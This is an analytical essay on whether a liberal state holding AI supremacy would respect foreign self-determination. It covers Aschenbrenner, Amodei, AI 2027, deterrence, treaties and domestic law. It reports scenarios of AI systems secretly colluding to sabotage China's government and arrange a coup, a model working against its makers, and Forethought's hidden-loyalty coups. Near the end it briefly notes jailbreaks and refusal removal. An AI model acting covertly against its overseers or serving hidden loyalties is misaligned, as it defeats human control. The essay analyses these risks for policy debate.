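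Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China and its other adversaries a deal once it is clear that America will win. The United States would guarantee "noninterference in their affairs" and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear technology. He notes that American military power ultimately backed that system.

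This offer would be less intrusive than the entente, because the Communist Party could keep governing China as it liked. But the offer is conditional, and someone would have to check that China kept to the terms, perhaps by inspecting its data centres. Enforcement could also mean military action, as when the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

Aschenbrenner supports the offer mainly for prudential reasons. A rival that was about to lose might try to sabotage Western AI projects or provoke a military standoff, and he wants to give it a better option. This is modus vivendi toleration, and the reason for it would weaken as the American lead grew. He does not explain what would then hold the United States to its guarantee.

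Aschenbrenner also writes that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and that he wants "radically different values" to flourish. This could be a principled reason to leave other societies alone even when they could no longer resist, but it could equally be a reason to remove dictators, since they prevent their own citizens from living by different values. He uses it only to explain why no dictator should control superintelligence.

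### The fate of China's government in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a story about how superintelligence might arrive, with two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, an American oversight committee votes six to four to slow down after the leading company's best AI system appears to be working against its makers. The president then has that company take over most of its American competitors' computing power, which leaves it with five times as much as its Chinese rival. Chinese leaders fear they will never catch up. They want both countries to slow down and consider going to war if the United States refuses, but talks in December 2027 produce no agreement.

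Later in the story the two countries make a deal, but the Chinese government does not last long. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, and then elections. Both countries' AI systems had been planning this for years.

This scenario resembles the fairer version of Walzer's Algerian example, in which outsiders harmlessly remove the dictators so that people can vote. The scenario even begins with protests by Chinese citizens. Walzer could still object that the citizens had no chance to decide whether AI systems should arrange a coup on their behalf.

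Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to predict accurately, and they state that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation and that they disagree with many of the choices in both versions. In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think should happen. In that plan, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI development, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The same summary describes the earlier scenario as ending in either human extinction or an "irreversible concentration of power". On that reading, the slowdown ending is a bad outcome even though China becomes a democracy.

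### Means, targets and promises

None of these writers proposes invading a dictatorship to install a democracy. Amodei comes closest to liberal hegemony in his first essay, where he calls for a coalition that spreads democracy and economic benefits, but he would rely mainly on inducements, information and the threat of superior force.

| Text | Means | Target | Promised restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
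| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Military superiority, shared benefits and AI services that autocracies cannot block | Autocracies' ability to compete, and eventually their form of government | No coercion of people who refuse AI, but no promise to autocracies |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Chip controls, covert disruption and containment | AI-powered repression, or autocracy itself in the stronger version | Limits on AI mostly within democracies, and a taboo on some attacks with autonomous weapons |
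| *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Conditional membership, chip controls and joint defence | AI-powered repression | Members keep authority over their own affairs |
| Anthropic's *2028* | Chip controls and exports of American AI | China's ability to compete in AI | None, though it does not seek regime change |
| *Situational Awareness* | A decisive military lead, followed by a deal | Rivals' access to dangerous technology | Non-interference for rivals that accept the deal |
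| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (a forecast) | A coup planned by AI systems | China's government | None |

### Objections to the entente

Corr (2025) admires the entente, but *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* inadvertently shows why China might reject it. In Corr's reading, democracies would first offer China the benefits of AI if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. They would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that citizens could build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr thinks this could be peaceful. But Chinese leaders can also read the plan, and they have warned their officials about "peaceful evolution" for decades. They would have little reason to stop competing if the reward came with a scheme to end their rule. A guarantee of non-interference like Aschenbrenner's would make the offer more attractive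 to them, but democracies would have to give up the second stage.

The physicist Max Tegmark (2024) argues in *The Hopium Wars* that the entente would be disastrous even for the democracies. He objects above all to Amodei's call for "scaling quickly", which he takes to mean racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people can. If the West races, he expects China to race too, and both to cut corners on safety. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone can control it, and predicts an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because everyone would lose, whoever finished first.

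Tegmark would rather develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes such as medical research or safer driving. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for medicines and aircraft, and companies could not deploy AGI until they had given quantitative evidence that it was safe. He thinks the United States and China would both adopt such standards out of self-interest. This would leave the Chinese regime alone, but Tegmark expects the two powers to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into following their example. The coercion would be over AI regulation, regardless of a state's form of government.

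He presents his case as independent of anyone's ethical or geopolitical preferences, so it is not a defence of toleration. If researchers found a reliable way to control AGI, his main objection to the entente would disappear, and the Chinese government would be no safer. Aschenbrenner thinks the alternative, an agreement between countries, would be unstable because a country could win a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He also thinks only a country with a comfortable lead can risk slowing down for safety. The dispute depends partly on whether Chinese leaders would see uncontrolled AGI mainly as a danger to themselves or as a chance to win.

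A critic in Current Affairs makes a more political objection, calling Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies childlike and "Manichean". In a passage also posted as *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, the critic blames nationalism for Amodei's view of China as an existential threat. This is a little unfair, because Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he worries about, behind only the Chinese Communist Party. But he worries mainly that democracies will turn AI against their own citizens, and pays much less attention to what they might do to foreigners. He does so although the United States, the coalition's most likely leader, captured one head of state and helped to kill another in the first two months of 2026.

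### How close any state is to AI supremacy

No state has AI supremacy in late 2026. The United States is well ahead of China in computing power, but its lead in model quality is smaller. Anthropic cites an analysis of production plans, which found that China's Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures leave out other chipmakers in both countries. Another study Anthropic cites estimated that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

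Chinese models are closer to American ones than this would suggest. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. It attributed China's progress to talented researchers, smuggled or remotely rented American chips, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and campaigns for tighter controls on them, so it has a stake in this explanation. But it also cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who said Chinese developers use distillation as a shortcut.

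Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies worry about falling further behind for lack of computing power, but it warns that China could come close to matching American models by 2028 if the United States does not tighten its controls.

Nobody knows how large a lead would be enough for AI supremacy. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, Aschenbrenner thinks one to three years could be decisive, and Amodei assumes three years in his comparison with medieval swordsmen. A lead of several months is shorter than all of these, but Aschenbrenner adds that months could be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its own successors without human help. The country with the most computing power could then run the most automated researchers, and its lead might grow quickly, though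 rivals might keep up by stealing or distilling its models.

Even a large lead in AI models would give the United States supremacy only if the government could use it to defeat other states' armed forces. That may be difficult, because the best models belong to private companies and China has nuclear weapons. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would be reliable against a "country of geniuses", which might locate submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches, though he says these things may not be feasible. Until they are, China's nuclear weapons give its government protection that most autocracies lack, including Venezuela and Iran, which the United States attacked without needing AI supremacy.

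## Whether a liberal holder of AI supremacy would respect self-determination

No liberal state has ever been able to overthrow almost any government it chose with little risk or loss. The United States came closest after 1991, but Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons still limited what it could do, and it lost thousands of troops in the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan. AI supremacy could remove both limits. The holder would have less to fear from other regimes than any earlier great power, but also fewer practical reasons to leave them alone. Its conduct would depend on what it wanted, whom it could attack, what it would lose by attacking, and whether it had managed to place binding limits on itself beforehand.

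### Whether a secure state would still want to interfere

In Mearsheimer's account, a liberal state topples dictators partly because it believes in universal rights and partly because it expects to be safer among democracies. AI supremacy would weaken the second reason. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that the United States is already too secure to treat China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat. They expect several centres of power, but their reasoning would apply even more strongly to a state with no competitors. Their reasoning also fits Owen's finding that states impose institutions mostly when they feel insecure.

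However, a lead in AI is less dependable protection than an ocean. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, warns in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their systems. Stolen models might not be enough to catch up, since a country also needs the computing power to run them. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a RAND report, makes a similar point about infrastructure. But a nervous holder would still want to inspect foreign data centres and restrict foreign supplies of chips. At first it would interfere with AI programmes, not constitutions. If it came to believe that dictators cheat on agreements on AI and democracies do not, it would have a security reason to want the dictators gone.

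Abundance could make toleration easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the possibility that scarcity will largely disappear as a source of conflict. A state with plenty of everything would lose little by leaving a hostile regime in control of its own oil. It could also afford to take in anyone who wanted to leave a dictatorship, which would help many victims without overthrowing the regime, provided the dictator let them go. But wealth would also make wars more affordable. If an economy grew tenfold, a war as expensive as the one in Iraq would take up a tenth of the share of national income it did before.

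Liberals who were safe and rich would still believe in universal rights, because their safety and wealth would not make torture in another country any less wrong. AI might even make the moral case for intervention seem more urgent. Mill could advise foreigners to wait until a people freed itself, but Amodei fears that rulers with powerful AI could make themselves extremely difficult to overthrow. A liberal who shared this fear would think waiting meant abandoning those people for good.

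A liberal constitution is also a poor guide to how a state treats foreigners. Nonzero's *Winning the AI race could be bad*, written shortly before the attack on Iran in February 2026, points out that China has not launched a military assault on another country since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Since then, the United States has invaded Grenada, Panama and Iraq and bombed Serbia, among others. This record is a fair reply to the assumption that American supremacy would be harmless because Americans vote. It is weaker evidence of how China would use supremacy, because for most of those years China could not have sent an army far.

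### What nuclear weapons would still deter

A great power's main protection against forcible regime change is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that this protection has held because a disarming first strike, though physically possible, has been too expensive. The attacker has to find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy every silo and shoot down whatever survives. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI did most of the engineering and brought the interceptor down to $100,000, while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the advantage would shift to the side building interceptors.

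Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites could then search for submarines and mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors could be stationed in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. He thinks governments have been willing to accept that many deaths in other wars.

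Others doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence had devised them. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that deterrence will probably survive. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* discusses Germany's risky attack on France in 1940 and concludes that AI might identify the best gamble available, but that taking it would still be risky.

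The remaining doubt about whether a first strike would succeed matters especially for wars to spread democracy. A government that feared destruction might risk a strike with a 95 per cent chance of success. It is hard to imagine that, to bring democracy to another country, an elected government would accept a 5 per cent chance of losing its largest cities. Deterrence could therefore still prevent such a war even if it were too weak to rely on against a government that feared for its survival.

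Only nine states have nuclear weapons, though, and even they may be vulnerable to methods that involve no attack. Amodei suggests that surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. A government cannot credibly threaten nuclear war over a neighbour's economic growth or a change in its own citizens' opinions.

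### Cheap overthrow and expensive reconstruction

CSIS presents replacing soldiers with machines as an opportunity for restraint, since it would allow smaller armed forces and a lower defence budget. But it would also remove one of the main reasons for restraint, the risk to soldiers' lives. American opposition to action against Venezuela rose with the likely losses, and a president who could send drones instead of soldiers would have fewer American deaths to justify.

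AI would probably help an occupier less with building a democracy than with removing a dictator, because even with better weapons, an imposed leader would still have to please both a foreign patron and his own people. An occupier could use AI to monitor every conversation and arrest insurgents before they acted. This might end an insurgency, but it would require the kind of surveillance state that Amodei wants to treat as criminal. A liberal state may therefore find it easy to remove dictators but still hard to create liberal governments, so its restraint would depend partly on whether it regarded removing the dictator as success.

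Foreigners would still die in interventions fought with AI. Replacing American soldiers with robots would not have saved most of the Iraqi civilians who died after the 2003 invasion. A government that really believed in universal rights would count those deaths against its own policy. If a government counted only its own casualties, AI would make intervention seem much less harmful than it was.

### A worked illustration

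Suppose a state compares what it expects to gain from an intervention with what it expects to lose. Let *p* be the chance of success, *B* the benefit of success, *C* the cost, and *W* the weight the state gives to the other people's self-determination. It intervenes when

*p* × *B* > *C* + *W*.

It holds back if *W* is at least *p* × *B* − *C*. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

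| Situation | *p* | *B* | *C* | Weight needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long occupation with human soldiers | 0.2 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Cheap force, same chance of success | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Cheap force, better chance of success | 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 85 |
| The same, but the holder has less to fear | 0.9 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Certain success at no cost | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the first situation, even a state that gave self-determination no weight would hold back, because the burden of intervening (60) exceeds the expected gain (20). A state that gave it a weight of 10 would also hold back. Once the burden of using force becomes small, both states intervene, although their chance of success has not improved and their principles have not changed. To hold back, a state must give self-determination a weight of at least 15 in the second situation and at least 85 in the third.

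Greater security makes restraint more likely, but in this example it does not make up for the fall in costs. If the benefit of regime change is halved, the weight on self-determination needed for restraint falls from 85 to 40. A state that gave self-determination no weight would hold back only if the benefit fell from 100 to less than 6. The benefit could fall that far if the state wanted regime change only for its own safety, but this is unlikely if the state thinks it is rescuing millions of people from a tyrant.

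If intervention is certain to succeed and requires no sacrifice, a state has reason to hold back only if it gives self-determination at least as much weight as the whole benefit of intervening. Walzer's refusal to let Sweden drug the Algerians implies a weight that large. Mill's main argument for restraint is about the probability of success, *p*, and adds nothing to the weight of self-determination, *W*.

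Someone who regards self-determination as a right might object that it shouldn't be weighed against other things. For such a person, *W* is effectively infinite, at least until the regime begins a massacre. But a government contains many people, and voters replace its leaders. If every president had an independent 80 per cent chance of giving self-determination enough weight, the probability that ten in a row would do so would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

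### Information, advice and manipulation

Trying to change a regime by persuasion would take few resources and need not kill anyone, so the holder would have little reason to refrain apart from respect for self-determination. Amodei's proposals range from information that a dictatorship cannot block to AI advisers that would help citizens undermine it, and they differ in how much they threaten self-determination.

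Uncensored news mostly helps a people choose their government. Someone who reads it can still prefer the current one, and a preference formed without knowledge of the alternatives is weak evidence of consent. A government whose claim to rule rests on its people's right to choose has little ground to object when they learn more about what they are choosing, even if foreigners have overridden its law to inform them.

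Advice to dissidents is a harder case. An AI system that explains to a student how strikes work does little more than a library book, but one that plans the strike, writes the speeches and tells the organisers which general is ready to defect is a participant. A movement with thousands of foreign AI systems planning its strategy around the clock might win without the kind of bargains that Walzer saw the Sandinistas make at home, and the state that supplied the systems could choose which faction received the best ones.

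There is a good argument for helping dissidents whose ruler also has foreign help. Amodei says that China exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. Giving dissidents tools to hide from that surveillance could fall under a modern, non-violent version of Mill's exception for tyrants whom a foreign power keeps in office. The argument would not cover helping dissidents in China, whose government builds its own surveillance systems.

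Manipulation, by contrast, overrides choice even if it leads people to a better government. Amodei warns that an AI companion which knew someone for years might be able to brainwash them into almost any ideology. His concern is unscrupulous rulers, but a liberal state could use the same method to produce liberals, doing through conversation what Walzer's chemical does. The boundary between persuasion and manipulation would be hard to police, because a system could manipulate people using only true statements, by learning which ones worked on whom. One reasonable test is whether the sponsor would be willing to tell its audience who was paying and how the system chose what to say to them. A covert campaign fails this test. It is also the kind of interference that a liberal government could most easily excuse to itself, because it requires no violence.

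### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

A holder of AI supremacy might sincerely intend to leave other countries alone, but those countries would have trouble believing it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would refrain from "trampling", which means using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A promise not to trample is narrower than a promise not to interfere, because a country can survive interference such as a coup.

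Patell and Guest argue that a state's present incentives and intentions may not last. A financial or reputational penalty that seems large today could seem trivial to a state that AI had made vastly richer and more powerful. A new president may also have different aims, and a sitting president's aims may change once domination becomes possible.

Their model has two countries. Country A will soon gain a decisive advantage, and country B must choose whether to start a preventive war before that happens. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B does not. Suppose that each side would lose 20 in a war and that an aggressive A would later gain 100 by crushing B. If A gives up 10 as a gesture of goodwill, B learns nothing, because an aggressive A would do the same to finish with 90 instead of losing 20 in a war.

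A penalty that applies only if A breaks its promise is better in principle, because it changes what A will want to do later. But a penalty of 10 would still leave an aggressive A with 90. The penalty has to reach 100, the whole gain from breaking the promise, before A prefers to keep its word. B cannot see how much weight A gives to self-determination, so it wants to make breaking the promise worse for A instead. But after A has gained its advantage, there may be nobody left who can impose the penalty.

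Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases. B will not be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that A will get one or that A would abuse it, so some reassurance may be enough to prevent a preventive war. This is a sensible aim, but it does not guarantee that B will keep its independence, because B could be reassured enough not to attack and still be wrong about the danger.

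### Treaties, shared control and retaliation

States could sign treaties protecting each other's autonomy before any of them has a large lead. They would not yet know who will need protection, much like Rawls's parties behind the veil of ignorance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each country would prefer to hold back if it could be sure that the others would too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would do better by cheating. The paper cites a war game in which countries regularly attacked when they were falling behind. The players had no treaty to protect other states' autonomy after one of them acquired the technology.

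But a treaty may stop working when it is most needed. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country with sole possession of superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and points out that it could then break any earlier agreement. Pimpale sees no reason for a state that is already ahead to sign a treaty that benefits only the others. A leading state whose AI was improving itself might also not expect to decline, and expecting to decline is one of the main reasons Ikenberry gives for a state to bind itself.

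A treaty that prevented anyone from gaining supremacy would be more useful than a promise about how to use it. Perry World House includes Brundage's case for verifying compliance by monitoring computing power, because few companies make advanced AI chips and large data centres are hard to hide. However, inspectors who know where the chips are may still not know who controls them.

Another remedy is to give other countries control over something the leader needs. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little influence over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to fight the host as well as the country it was already attacking. The arrangement would have to cover a large share of American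 computing power, which Congress would be unlikely to accept.

*Towards mutually assured cooperation* goes further and proposes a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight that its members can verify. Its value to other regimes would depend on its membership. A coalition of democracies might restrain a reckless president, as France and Germany tried to before the Iraq War. But its members could also agree to intervene, as several did in Libya. A programme that included China would protect the Chinese government much better, though China could use its share of control to protect governments that enslave or massacre their people.

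Rivals could also rely on their own ability to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any bid for AI dominance. If this worked, no state would gain supremacy, and the great powers would tolerate one another as a modus vivendi. But Pimpale warns that sabotage will be useless once the leader has already trained sufficiently capable systems, and that attacks on data centres could start a war. Brundage adds that nuclear deterrence took a long time to become fairly stable, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Even a stable arrangement among great powers would do little to protect Venezuela, which has no means of sabotaging American data centres.

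### Domestic law as a restraint

A country's own laws could still constrain its government after foreign rivals no longer could. Patell and Guest want Congress to have a greater say before the United States attacks another state. The War Powers Resolution normally requires a president who uses force without authorisation to stop within 60 days. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" and so did not trigger the limit.

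AI would make such definitions easier to evade. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill that would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict". Its definition covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An autonomous attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Covert action is even harder to control, because in extraordinary circumstances a president is allowed to inform only eight members of Congress.

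Congress could rewrite these laws, but it would need a reason to enforce them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. The backlash against the wars in Iraq and Iran came after those wars had gone badly. If AI made interventions quick and successful, the public might see no reason to punish the president for them.

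### Whether the holder would stay liberal

Domestic law protects foreigners only if the state continues to obey it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. At present, anyone attempting a coup needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

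- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might deploy them without settling what they should do if an order is illegal.
- **Hidden loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems build successors that secretly serve him or her, until some of those successors control weapons.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack the armed forces or plan a political takeover.

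All three require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to depend on it, but a state with AI supremacy would probably meet both conditions. Forethought adds that a successful coup in the leading country could give its organisers effective control over the rest of the world, possibly for a very long time. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system able to defeat every foreign army would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else at home.

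A coup leader with no universal creed might leave foreign constitutions alone as long as foreigners obeyed, much as Napoleon left the defeated monarchs of Austria and Prussia on their thrones. Other countries would still be worse off than under a liberal holder in one important respect, because voters in a liberal state can replace a government that intervenes too often, as they have in the United States, but could not remove the leader of a successful coup.

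Several of Forethought's proposed safeguards would also help reassure foreigners. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, share the most capable systems among independent bodies, and ensure that no single person commands enough of these systems to stage a coup. An attack on another country would then need the cooperation of more people. But these measures are meant to stop illegitimate power at home, and an elected president with the support of Congress could comply with all of them and still overthrow a foreign government.

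### Rules for the AI systems themselves

AI systems could in theory take over the soldier's role of refusing improper orders. Forethought recommends that developers forbid their systems from helping with coups, and Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the published documents that describe how a model should behave. For example, an American model could be instructed to follow the UN Charter.

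The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude must never help any person or group, including Anthropic, try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. The company compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such attempts have historically needed. It also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to respect existing institutions and ways of life.

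How much this would protect other regimes depends on what counts as legitimate. Under the constitution, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, is accountable to courts, elections or a free press, and is acting openly. A general planning a coup fails all three tests. A liberal government that openly announces a war against a dictator, with its legislature's approval, meets them much better, although the people it would govern have had no vote. The passages on pluralism favour restraint, but they call for judgement and are not absolute prohibitions. Anthropic also says that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a foreign government could not assume that a military version would follow the same rules.

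A clearer rule about sovereignty would fill part of this gap, but foreign governments would have to trust that it worked. Patell and Guest note that users can often get models to do things their developers have forbidden, and that anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse. Other countries would also need to know that the United States had no secret models without the rule. Even a model that refused to plan an invasion might help invent a material or engine that made the invasion easy. A rule that no later government could remove would also be dangerous, because nobody could correct a mistake in it.
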